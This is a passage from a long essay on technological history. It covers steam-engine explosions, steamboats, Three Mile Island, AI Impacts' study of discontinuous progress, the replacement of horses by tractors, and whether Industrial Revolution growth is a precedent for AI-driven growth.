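or about ten weeks. Steam's share of growth was much larger between 1850 and 1870, at about 16%. If the patent had made every kind of steam power 16 years late, including railways, the economy of 1870 would have been about two and a half years behind. To get a delay of a decade, steam would have to have been worth four times as much as Crafts estimates. His figures leave out spillovers into other industries, but they would have to be very large to make up the difference.

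### The Greenwich explosion

In a letter of 1769, Watt described plans for engines driven by high-pressure steam. He never built one that worked by steam pressure alone, and he spent much of his life discouraging others from building them. He had a business reason to dislike these engines, but they were also dangerous.

In 1803 a builder at East Greenwich bought one of Trevithick's engines to pump water from the foundations of a tide mill. The local history *Trevithick boiler explosion East Greenwich* (2024) reports that the fire was in direct contact with the cast-iron boiler, which became red hot on Sunday 4 September and burnt out some of its joints. The builders kept using it. On the Thursday, the apprentice in charge went off to catch eels under the building, leaving the safety valve wedged shut. A labourer noticed the engine running too fast and stopped it but did not remove the wedge.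 The engine was no longer using steam, so the pressure rose until the boiler burst. The blast threw a piece weighing about 560 pounds some 125 yards into the air. Three men died at once, and a fourth died of his burns three days later.

The Times said that Watt's engines would not explode in this way, and that engineers should design safety valves that workmen could not shut at will. Trevithick made similar changes. He wrote that he would never again let the fire touch cast iron, and would fit two safety valves. He also planned to add a pressure gauge whose mercury would blow out and release the steam if a valve stuck.

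The explosion doesn't seem to have hurt Trevithick's sales much. Less than a month later, he wrote that nobody had stopped using an engine because of it and that customers had ordered engines totaling more than 700 horsepower. That was about 2% of all the steam power in Britain in 1800. He had good reason to sound optimistic, and he didn't say how many of the orders came after the explosion. But his letters from the following year describe new engines at ironworks, a coal pit and a glove factory.

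By Trevithick's account, Boulton and Watt also used the accident to press Parliament in 1804 for a ban on his engines as a danger to the public, and his business partner Samuel Homfray went to London to prevent it. The government sent engineers to test the engines instead. A ban would have stopped every British maker of high-pressure engines at once, a far greater effect than the explosion had.

People still feared high-pressure steam engines. In 1822 a boiler burst at a glue factory in Camberwell, south London, killing two workmen. The Manchester Guardian blamed the "baneful practice" of using high-pressure engines, in a report reprinted in Princeton University's *The Inconvenience of a Blow Up* (2012). This fear may have slowed the engines' spread in Lancashire, though until about 1830 cheap coal alone was enough to explain why mills there did not buy them.

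### American steamboats

High-pressure engines spread fastest on the Mississippi and its tributaries, where they also killed the most people. Evans's engines suited boats because they were light. A 24-horsepower engine of his design weighed half a ton, a quarter as much as one of Watt's type. Evans was sure his boilers were perfectly safe. He made them cylindrical to spread the pressure evenly, and came to recommend building them from large sheets of wrought iron, strongly riveted together.

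The engineer Daniel French adapted Evans's design for the *Washington*, a large river steamboat commanded by Henry Shreve. Its boiler exploded on its first trip down the Ohio, killing seven passengers and three crew. (*High-Pressure, Part I* dates the explosion to 1817, but most histories say June 1816.) In 1817 the only steamboat built by Evans's own family exploded too, killing eleven. Shreve corrected a fault in the *Washington*'s safety valves and returned the boat to service. Passengers stayed away at first but came back after it made a record trip upriver from New Orleans in 1817.

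Boiler explosions killed about 1,500 people on the western rivers up to 1848, or nearly fifty a year. Steamboat traffic grew rapidly anyway. The number of boats rose from 69 in 1820 to 187 in 1830, doubling about every seven years. One steamboat reached New Orleans every other day in 1820, more than four a day in 1840, and nearly eight a day in 1850. Some builders chose low-pressure engines, but high-pressure engines became standard in the 1830s.

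People had strong reasons to accept the risk of using steamboats. Before steamboats, crews had to haul or pole keelboats against the current. Shipping a hundred pounds of goods upriver from New Orleans to Louisville cost about five dollars in the early days of steam, about sixty cents by the early 1830s, and as little as fifteen cents in the 1840s.

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required boiler inspections every six months, but it set no standard for a sound boiler and let judges appoint inspectors who often knew little about steam. Explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress passed a much stricter law. It required inspectors to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and required engineers and pilots to have licences. It also set a maximum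 pressure and created a board of inspectors to enforce the rules.

Deaths from explosions fell in the following years, although the 1852 law covered only passenger boats and inspectors sometimes missed dangerous repairs. In 1865 the *Sultana*'s boilers exploded near Memphis, killing more than 1,100 people.

An effective law came 36 years after the *Washington* explosion, when steamboats were already in wide use. The explosions must have kept some travellers at home, so adoption might have been faster without them. But the figures show no slowdown, and railways contributed more to the boats' eventual decline than fear did.

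### Technologies that stopped improving

Long stalls in technology are common even without an accident. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looks at eleven measures of performance, such as the fuel efficiency of tractors and the length of bridges. It finds 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average, while the periods of progress between them averaged 20 years.

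The causes of these plateaus vary. The efficiency of steam power plants levelled off in 1960, as engineers got closer to physical limits. The record altitude for a human has not risen since 1970, largely because governments stopped paying for trips to the Moon. AI Impacts found the plateaus by looking at graphs rather than by a statistical test, and the eleven measures are not a random sample. Still, they show that when progress stops after an accident, the accident may not be the reason.

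### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. About half of the core melted. The reactor building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and government studies found no measurable effect on the health of people nearby.

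After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, no American power company ordered another reactor for about thirty years. Orders had collapsed well before the accident, so it doesn't fully explain the gap. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 through 1978, and by the end of 1978 they had cancelled dozens.

Slower growth in electricity demand was one reason utilities cancelled nuclear plants. Until 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, and utilities planned for this to continue. After that year's oil crisis, growth dropped to 3% or less. A utility that expects 7% growth and gets 3% needs about a third less capacity after ten years than it planned. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which a nuclear accident can hardly explain.

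Costs were also rising. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of building each kilowatt of nuclear capacity roughly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, counting only plants that opened before the accident. Regulation was part of the reason. In 1971 a federal court ordered much fuller environmental reviews, and in 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new fire-protection rules. In 1976 California banned new reactors pending federal approval of a way to dispose of their waste.

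The accident therefore cannot explain most of the fall in reactor orders. Annual orders had already fallen by more than 35 before it happened. If utilities would otherwise have kept ordering about three reactors a year, the accident prevented at most three orders a year. Even that may overstate its effect, because utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

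The accident did more harm to projects already under construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then required changes to equipment, training and control rooms. Altering a half-built plant is expensive, and each extra year of construction added interest at very high rates. Utilities cancelled about fifty more reactors between 1980 and 1984. High interest rates and weak demand would have ended some of these projects anyway, and no simple comparison can separate the causes.

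After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, new rules required nuclear plants to have an emergency plan for the surrounding area. The county and state governments refused to take part in a plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, never entered commercial service. Before 1979, local officials would have had much less power to stop it.

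France and Sweden kept building reactors after Three Mile Island. France had begun a large nuclear programme in 1974 because it had little coal or oil of its own, and by about 1990 it was getting roughly three-quarters of its electricity from reactors. Sweden decided after a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power eventually, but it still finished the reactors it was building. Nuclear generation also grew in the United States, more than doubling between 1979 and 1990, because many of the plants begun earlier had opened.

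American orders for nuclear reactors would probably have stayed very low through the 1980s even without the Three Mile Island accident. The accident may have prolonged the lack of orders by making construction riskier for investors and turning the public against new plants. Polls showed majority support for more reactors in the mid-1970s, but most people were opposed by the early 1980s. The much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 and cheap natural gas in the 1990s would also have discouraged orders, so nobody can say how much longer orders stayed low because of Three Mile Island.

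### When a delay lasts

A local delay matters most when nobody else can carry on with the work. In the model of n independent teams, each with a yearly chance p of success, stopping one team for D years raises the expected wait by

(1 − e^(−(n−1)pD)) / (n(n−1)p) years.

If five teams each have a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year, stopping one of them for two years adds about three months to the expected wait. Stopping all five adds the full two years. By the same arithmetic, a pause by one AI company would cause a shorter delay than a pause by all of them. This assumes that stopped teams make no progress and keep their staff.

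Watt's patent restricted everyone in Britain who wanted to use a condenser, though Evans could ignore it in Philadelphia. The ban on high-pressure steam that Boulton and Watt wanted in 1804 would have restricted everyone who wanted to use it. A technical bottleneck can also hold everyone back, even without a law. The number of engineers who wanted high pressure made little difference until someone could make a strong boiler.

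If users can easily switch to an alternative, the economy loses little when a technology is delayed, but the technology is also easier to abandon. Shippers on the Mississippi had no good substitute for steamboats, so they kept using them despite the explosions. American utilities could burn coal instead of using nuclear power, while France had much less coal.

Public opinion tends to cause a lasting delay only if it changes what people are allowed to do. The *Washington*'s passengers came back within about a year, and no official could have stopped them. At Shoreham, opponents had the power to keep a finished plant closed even though other people were willing to buy its electricity.

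A delay can outlast its original cause, because an industry with no orders loses its suppliers and skilled workers. Cornish engines stopped improving partly because the mines were ordering fewer of them. When American utilities started building nuclear reactors again, they had to relearn how to do it. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget.

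## Whether new technologies arrive gradually or in jumps

Estimating how long an accident or a patent delayed a technology requires assuming how fast it would otherwise have improved. The simplest assumption is a steady rate, but some technologies have made centuries' worth of progress in a single step. If AI does the same, its past rate of improvement will be a poor guide to its future progress.

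AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to find out how often this happens. It looked for discontinuities, meaning jumps in a performance measure, sized by how many years of earlier progress they equal. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. (A summary published the same week gives the number as 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

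### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers started with inventions that somebody thought had caused a sudden advance, then looked for a measure with historical data. For each new data point, they estimated the earlier rate of progress and worked out how many years of it the new figure represented. If the earlier trend is a straight line,

jump = (new value − old value) / (past gain per year) − years since the old value.

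AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the old trend it arrives. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a jump robust if the new figure is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, which is a matter of judgement.

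The first Atlantic telegraph cable produced one of the largest jumps. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that speed, the 140-character message that AI Impacts uses as its standard would take about four hours, so the cable was at least forty times as fast as a ship. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, which fits a trend in which ships gained a constant amount of speed each year, about 2% of their 1858 speed.

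Another reasonable trend line gives a much smaller jump. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, estimates that the speed of steamships crossing the Atlantic doubled in about 50 years. At that pace, ships would have matched the cable after a little over five doublings, or about 270 years. That is still a large jump, but an eighth of the published figure.

The size of the jump also depends on the length of the message. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a ship was faster than the first transatlantic telegraph cable for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within about a month, and laying another that worked took eight years. Grace thinks the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years.

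### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts found ten events that caused a jump both large and robust.

| Date | Event | Measure | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working Atlantic cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
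| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

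Some of these jumps came more from unusual decisions than from new technology. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Germany built the Paris Gun, which could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, though it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

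The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes lacked the range, so their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record. They kept getting faster, and when they gained the range in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of the best liner. The missile of 1957 passed a similar threshold. Grace notes that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted that jump.

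### How common jumps are

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose the 38 trends because they seemed likely to have jumps, so it treats 32% as a rough upper limit for technologies in general. Even in this sample, large, robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of all progress. They were more common in secondary features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance or value.

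AI Impacts found no jump from several famous inventions. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because treatment was already improving quickly. AI Impacts also found no jump in either of the two AI trends it studied. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its rivals' trend.

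The forecaster Nuño Sempere used a less selective sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 of them (24%) had made a big jump at some point. He relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article, and guessed that closer study would confirm only about four of the twelve. He rated the steam engine a "maybe", with a medium-sized jump.

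By 1778, Watt's engine had almost twice the duty of Smeaton's best engine of 1772. At the long-run rate of 1.8% a year, that gain would have taken 36 years instead of six, so the jump seems to have been equal to about 30 years of progress. It would be larger measured against the rate before Watt, which was probably slower, but records of duty from those years are too sparse to be sure.

### What first versions are like

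Korzekwa looked for patterns in how major technologies begin, using cases that AI Impacts had collected. He found that the first version is almost always poor and improvement then usually speeds up. Less famous advances tend to come shortly before the famous one, and experts disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. He offers these as impressions and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

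The laser fits all four. Theodore Maiman built the first one in 1960, using a design that few of the researchers in the race expected to work. His rivals were attempting designs that were more practical but harder to get right. Maiman's laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication, but surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months. The highest intensity of artificial light had doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the laser arrived, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years, a roughly billionfold increase. Even the laser had a little-known forerunner, a flash lamp driven by explosives, which scientists developed during the Second World War.

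Newcomen's engine fits less well. It was useful from the start, so the first version was poor only if Papin's tube or Savery's pump counts as the first steam engine. Improvement was also slow to speed up, and the big savings in coal came more than half a century later. Experts kept disagreeing long after the engines worked, with Palmer disputing the Cornish results as late as 1838.

Korzekwa names the atomic bomb as an exception. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and they destroyed two cities. The bomb does fit the other patterns. Its builders disagreed widely about how powerful it would be, and some expected it to fail. By 1960, according to Korzekwa, some weapons released a thousand times as much energy for their weight as the first.

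He thinks the first bomb worked so well because its makers could not risk building a useless prototype. Their materials were extremely scarce, and they had to produce a weapon quickly and in secret. Critics reply that a feeble version was physically impossible, because a nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Physics clearly explains the size of the explosion. But lasers also had an enormous physical advantage over older lights, and the first one was still nearly useless. Failed attempts at a laser cost little, so Maiman did not need his first one to be practical.

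### Choosing the measure

The dispute over the bomb led to the broader objection that people can make almost any technology look gradual by choosing the measure afterwards. In energy per unit of weight, nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per unit of cost. The Atlantic telegraph made short messages much faster but did not help with long ones. If every invention is gradual on some measure, we cannot use that fact to predict how the next one will arrive.

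Whether a technology seems to arrive suddenly or gradually also depends on the starting date chosen. The steam engine seems to arrive suddenly if its history begins with Newcomen, but gradually if it begins with Papin or the steam-driven toys of antiquity.

Some critics would ignore past trends and look at physical limits instead. Splitting uranium releases millions of times as much energy as detonating the same weight of chemical explosive. Physicists could calculate this from the masses of atoms before anyone had built a bomb, but they could not have predicted it from the trend in earlier explosives. Air pressure likewise limits the force of an atmospheric engine, and engineers can calculate that limit without knowing the history of engines.

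However, a physical limit is little help in predicting when anyone will approach it. Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and engineers spent the rest of the century bringing engines closer to the limit it set. People can also get the limit wrong, as Palmer did. For AI this is a serious difficulty, because there is no accepted theory of how intelligent a machine can be.

The objection about measures is harder to answer. It helps to choose the measure before looking at the data, and to choose one that people were paying to improve. One reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, as the arrival of European ships was for the Aztecs, even though those ships had improved over centuries.

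### The gradualist answer

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the same disagreement about AI to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Hanson expected AI to develop over decades, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions had. In late 2021, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues discussed the question with Yudkowsky in writing over several days.

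Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave two reasons to expect gradual progress. Making an invention valuable usually takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it could be, the more people work on it. By the time somebody builds a version that matters, others have usually built slightly worse ones. On this view, the Wright brothers could surprise everyone because the first aeroplanes were worth so little that hardly anyone was trying to build one. Christiano therefore expected powerful AI to come from "a giant industry rather than an innovation".

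Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said this doesn't show that the work brings steady gains or that a weaker version always exists first. His ally Rob Bensinger added that what people find important has no bearing on physics. He imagined someone in 1800 learning that an entirely new kind of physics would one day make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. He argued that this person could learn almost nothing from the history of ships and buildings about whether such a bomb could also destroy the Earth, and would do better to study the physics. He thought that people with questions about intelligence would likewise do better to study intelligence itself.

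Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that history still gives a starting estimate. If about one technology in twenty has a sudden, enormous effect, 5% is a sensible first guess at the chance that a new one will. Learning that a bomb uses entirely new physics is a good reason to raise that estimate. Shah saw no equivalent reason for AI, because he expected human-level systems to be larger versions of existing ones. Richard Ngo, who was broadly sympathetic to Bensinger's point, thought history also suggests that great leaps of insight are rare and that people tend to overestimate how different a new technology is.

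Yudkowsky complained that gradualist arguments sound convincing but often fail. He had heard that Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to run Apple, though gradualism would seem to predict many people that close to him. Christiano answered that past technologies are much better evidence about AI than differences between people. Batteries, solar panels and computers improve a little in most years, and he thought any forecasting method had to explain why.

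The AI Impacts data give Christiano some support, since jumps were rarer in measures close to what people were paying for. The atomic bomb is the clearest case against him, because a huge, well-funded project still produced an enormous jump. But that project's budget was also a jump, far above anything governments had spent on explosives research before. Bensinger's argument is a better reason to doubt very low estimates of the chance of a jump than to expect one. It holds only if human-level AI needs something as new as nuclear physics was in 1945, and we can't tell from the history of other technologies whether it does.

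### Horses and tractors

A technology can also improve gradually but replace its rivals suddenly. Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues this in the essay *Horses* (2025). Engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and for most of that time horses were unaffected. Then most of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Jones suggests that AI could replace human workers in the same way.

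An average of 20% a decade is reasonable, and Crafts's coal figures give almost exactly that. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong 2026) puts the share of heat that engines turned into work at 0.5% in about 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% by 1850 and 20% by 1900. On these figures, efficiency rose 28% a decade overall, but nearly 40% a decade from 1800 to 1850 and 15% a decade from 1850 to 1900. The records of duty, the work an engine did per unit of coal, are even more uneven.

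Better steam engines did not replace the horse, though. *Learning more from horse employment history* explains that railways quickly destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought goods and passengers that needed local transport, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. American farmers in 1900 used steam mostly for threshing, and very few ploughed with it, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

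Design limitations, rather than fuel efficiency, had kept the petrol tractor from replacing farm horses sooner. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes early tractors as huge machines that could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops. Henry Ford began mass-producing a small tractor in 1917, and in 1924 the Farmall became the first that could cultivate row crops. Manufacturers introduced rubber tyres in 1932, which made tractors far better at hauling, and within six years 95% of new tractors had them.

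Jones's dates are also somewhat too neat. The table gives Olmstead and Rhode's estimates for American farms.

| Year | Power of horses and mules (million horsepower) | Power of tractors (million horsepower) | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 14% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 72% (1959) |

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, a decline of about 90% over roughly forty years. Animal power fell by 53% between 1930 and 1950, and more than half of farms still had a horse or mule in 1950. Tractors did not outnumber the animals until the 1950s. The 1954 farm census counted 4.7 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

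Jones's point fits towns better. The United States had about 2.1 million horses off farms in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925, a fall of more than 80% in five years. Most of these horses probably pulled loads along roads, and lorries could do this as soon as they were cheap enough. Tractors took over the farm horse's many jobs one at a time. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

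### Why replacement can be sudden

An owner keeps a horse only if its work is worth more than its upkeep. *Learning more from horse employment history* illustrates this with a horse that can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles a day. A farmer with one of each has 3 acres to plough and can sell any spare haulage. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can plough the other two and still haul 30 ton-miles. Without the horse, the tractor has to plough all three acres and can haul only 20 ton-miles.

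A day of the horse's work is therefore worth the price of 10 ton-miles of haulage. As more tractors and lorries compete to haul goods, that price falls. Once 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without it, even though it can plough as well as ever. A small fall in the price of haulage can thus be enough to make the horse not worth keeping.

If every owner had the same costs, they would all give up their horses at the same moment. In practice farms differ. Suppose the most reluctant owner will switch only when machine work costs 1/k of the price at which the keenest owner switches. If machines improve by a fraction r each year, so that the same money buys 1 + r times as much work, replacement takes

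ln(k) / ln(1 + r) years.

If a technology improves by 20% a decade and owners' break-even prices differ by a factor of two, it takes 38 years for switching to become worthwhile for all of them. For everyone to switch within 20 years, those prices would have to be within 44% of each other. If the technology's cost halved every year, the switch would take little more than three years even if break-even prices differed tenfold. Slow, smooth progress can therefore cause sudden replacement only where users are very similar, while fast progress can cause it almost anywhere.

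Horses also became cheaper to keep as tractors spread and demand for hay fell. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which kept some horses at work for longer. Farmers who already owned a horse could keep using it for years after it stopped being worth buying a new one. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the change to tractors was therefore much faster than the number of animals suggests.

### What AI has done since 2020

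Grace and Korzekwa meant their work to help people judge what AI would do. If AI followed the patterns Korzekwa found, important new abilities would first appear in systems that worked poorly and then improve very quickly, while experts kept disagreeing about what was possible. Sempere guessed that AI had about a 30% chance of making a large, robust jump.

Korzekwa's expectations have held up well. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote fluent text but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. By late 2026, the best models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Experts had disagreed about whether language models could ever reason at this level, and many doubted it until it happened. AI has also become a giant industry, as Christiano expected.

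Whether this progress included a jump depends on the measure. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had announced a few months before, had 17 billion. But GPT-3 predicted text about as well as the trend from smaller models implied. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that it was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

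Smooth progress has still had sudden results. Chess ratings predict how often one player will beat another. A program whose rating rises steadily by 50 points a year takes about 15 years to go from scoring 10% against a given opponent to 90%. Mathematics has an even sharper threshold, because a nearly correct proof settles nothing. A modest gain in ability can solve a problem that has been open for decades, much as a modest gain in range let aeroplanes break the record for crossing the Atlantic.

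The rate of progress has risen, partly because AI now helps with the research. A study of single jumps can miss this kind of change in a trend's slope. However, AI Impacts found that slope changes and jumps tend to occur together. In 14 of the 15 trends where progress sharply changed speed, at least one change coincided with a jump. The main disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky remains open because it was about AI that can do nearly everything people can, and no such system exists yet.

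## Whether the growth of the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for AI

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without changing the trend, as Halperin (2026) points out in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*. Even a technology that improves very suddenly may therefore have little effect on the growth rate of the whole economy. The Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of growth speeding up, so people who expect AI to bring explosive growth often cite it as a precedent.

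Some forecasters expect AI to raise growth above 20% a year, which no rich country has come close to sustaining. People who treat the Industrial Revolution as a precedent reply that someone in 1700 would have been just as doubtful about modern growth, and would have been wrong. By 1850, the growth of British income per head had risen about fifteenfold, from 0.07% a year to 1.02%, so a tenfold rise today may not be absurd either.

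### How large the acceleration was

How many times faster growth became depends heavily on the starting rate, because that rate is so close to zero. British growth averaged about 0.2% a year over the five centuries to 1770, and from that rate the rise is only fivefold. Halperin's round numbers for the leading economies are 0.01% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 2% today, a two-hundredfold rise.

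The acceleration was also slow. Britain's growth rate took about two centuries to rise fifteenfold, an average increase of 1.4% a year. To rise tenfold in a single decade, a growth rate would have to increase by about 26% a year. Britain's history is a precedent for a large rise in growth, but not for one that fast.

### Clancy's test

Clancy has a different objection. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, the economy fairly often grew at ten times its long-run average for a single year. Today, growth at ten times the world's long-run average is much rarer.

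Ten times 0.07% is only 0.7%, and an ordinary good harvest could raise output by that much. If yearly growth averaged 0.07% with a standard deviation (the typical size of its ups and downs) of 4 percentage points and followed a bell curve, it would exceed 0.7% in about 44% of years. In a modern economy that averages 2% growth with a standard deviation of 2 points, a year of 20% growth would be nine standard deviations above average. People in 1700 had lived through many years of growth at the later, faster rate, but hardly anyone in a rich country has seen a year of 20% growth.

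Clancy then measures the British acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth and applies a rise of the same size to the present:

equivalent growth today = current growth + (British rise / British standard deviation) × current standard deviation

For the richest economies, this comes to about 2.8% a year, which would double income every 25 years instead of every 35. That would be a big improvement but far short of explosive growth.

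British growth rose by 0.95 percentage points, and adding that to today's 2% gives almost the same answer, just under 3%. The acceleration was enormous as a ratio but modest in percentage points, and Clancy's test gives a reason to prefer the percentage points.

Yearly variation may be the wrong basis for comparison, though. Before industrialisation it came largely from harvests, wars and epidemics, and a good year often just made up for a bad one. In the nineteenth century growth began to last, partly because the economy shrank less often. Comparing averages over several decades would therefore make the British acceleration look more exceptional. It might not raise Clancy's 2.8%, however, because American growth has been so steady over long periods that even a small lasting change would now be exceptional too.

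The test is a good argument against finding a tenfold rise more plausible because it has happened before, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could remove whatever now limits growth.

### One long acceleration

Other arguments are based on a much longer record, going back to the beginning of farming or earlier. They usually concern total world output instead of income per head, because for most of history extra output led mainly to more people. Halperin estimates that world output took about 100,000 years to double in the distant past, compared with a few decades now.

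One reading of this record is that growth has been speeding up all along. David Roodman fitted a model of this kind to world output in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Without its random fluctuations, the central idea is

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

where Y is world output, t is time, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = a × Y^b. If b is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate. If b is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. The blog post Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the feedback behind this: people have ideas, ideas raise output, and more output supports more people, who have more ideas.

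Mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose b is 0.5 and the economy is growing by 1% a year. It takes about 59 years to double. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, so the next one takes 41 years, then 29, then 21. The number of doublings is infinite, but their lengths add up to only 200 years. In general,

years until infinite output = 1 / (b × g)

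with g written as a fraction, so that 1% is 0.01. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also gives about 200 years from 1% growth.

The model predicts infinite output at a finite date. Output cannot be infinite, so the model must break down before then. Cold Takes reports that Roodman's extrapolation puts that date in this century. Other estimates vary a great deal with the period used. According to AI Impacts, growth from about 500 to 1000 implies a date around 2100, while growth from 1300 to 1950 implies a date in the late twentieth century, which has already passed.

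World output has also fallen behind the trend. It grew by roughly 1% a year in 1850. With b at 0.5, it should have grown by 4% a year in 2000 and should be growing by about 8% now, but the actual rate is around 3%. A common explanation is that the feedback stopped when richer families began having fewer children, so that more output no longer led to more people. AI might restore it, since a richer economy can pay for more AI systems to do research even if its population is shrinking.

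### Separate growth modes

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson modelled the same historical record as a sequence of separate growth modes, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. Growth was extremely slow before farming, faster after farming began about 10,000 years ago, and far faster after the Industrial Revolution. On this view, the present rate could continue for a long time, but a new mode could also begin.

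Hanson concluded that if the next change in growth resembled earlier ones, world output might start doubling every two weeks or less sometime in the following century. Even if the next growth mode doubled output only every two years, and lasted for twenty doublings, it would be over in forty years.

These figures depend heavily on guesses about the distant past. Suppose output doubled every 1,000 years under farming and doubles every 25 now. Growth became 40 times faster, and another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to about seven and a half months. The same method gives 15 months if output under farming doubled every 500 years, and less than four months if it doubled every 2,000. Only two such transitions have occurred, which is also very little evidence about the size of a third. Cold Takes describes Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but says there is no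 strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern.

The historical evidence doesn't clearly favour either reading. Clark (2014), in *The Industrial Revolution*, finds that growth in England's economic efficiency rose from near zero to almost 1% a year within about fifty years of 1800, which looks like a new mode of growth. But a very crude analysis by AI Impacts, *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, finds that the growth of world output at that time was almost exactly on its long-run trend. Britain was a small part of the world, so a sudden change there could look gradual in the world total.

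### Doubts about the early data

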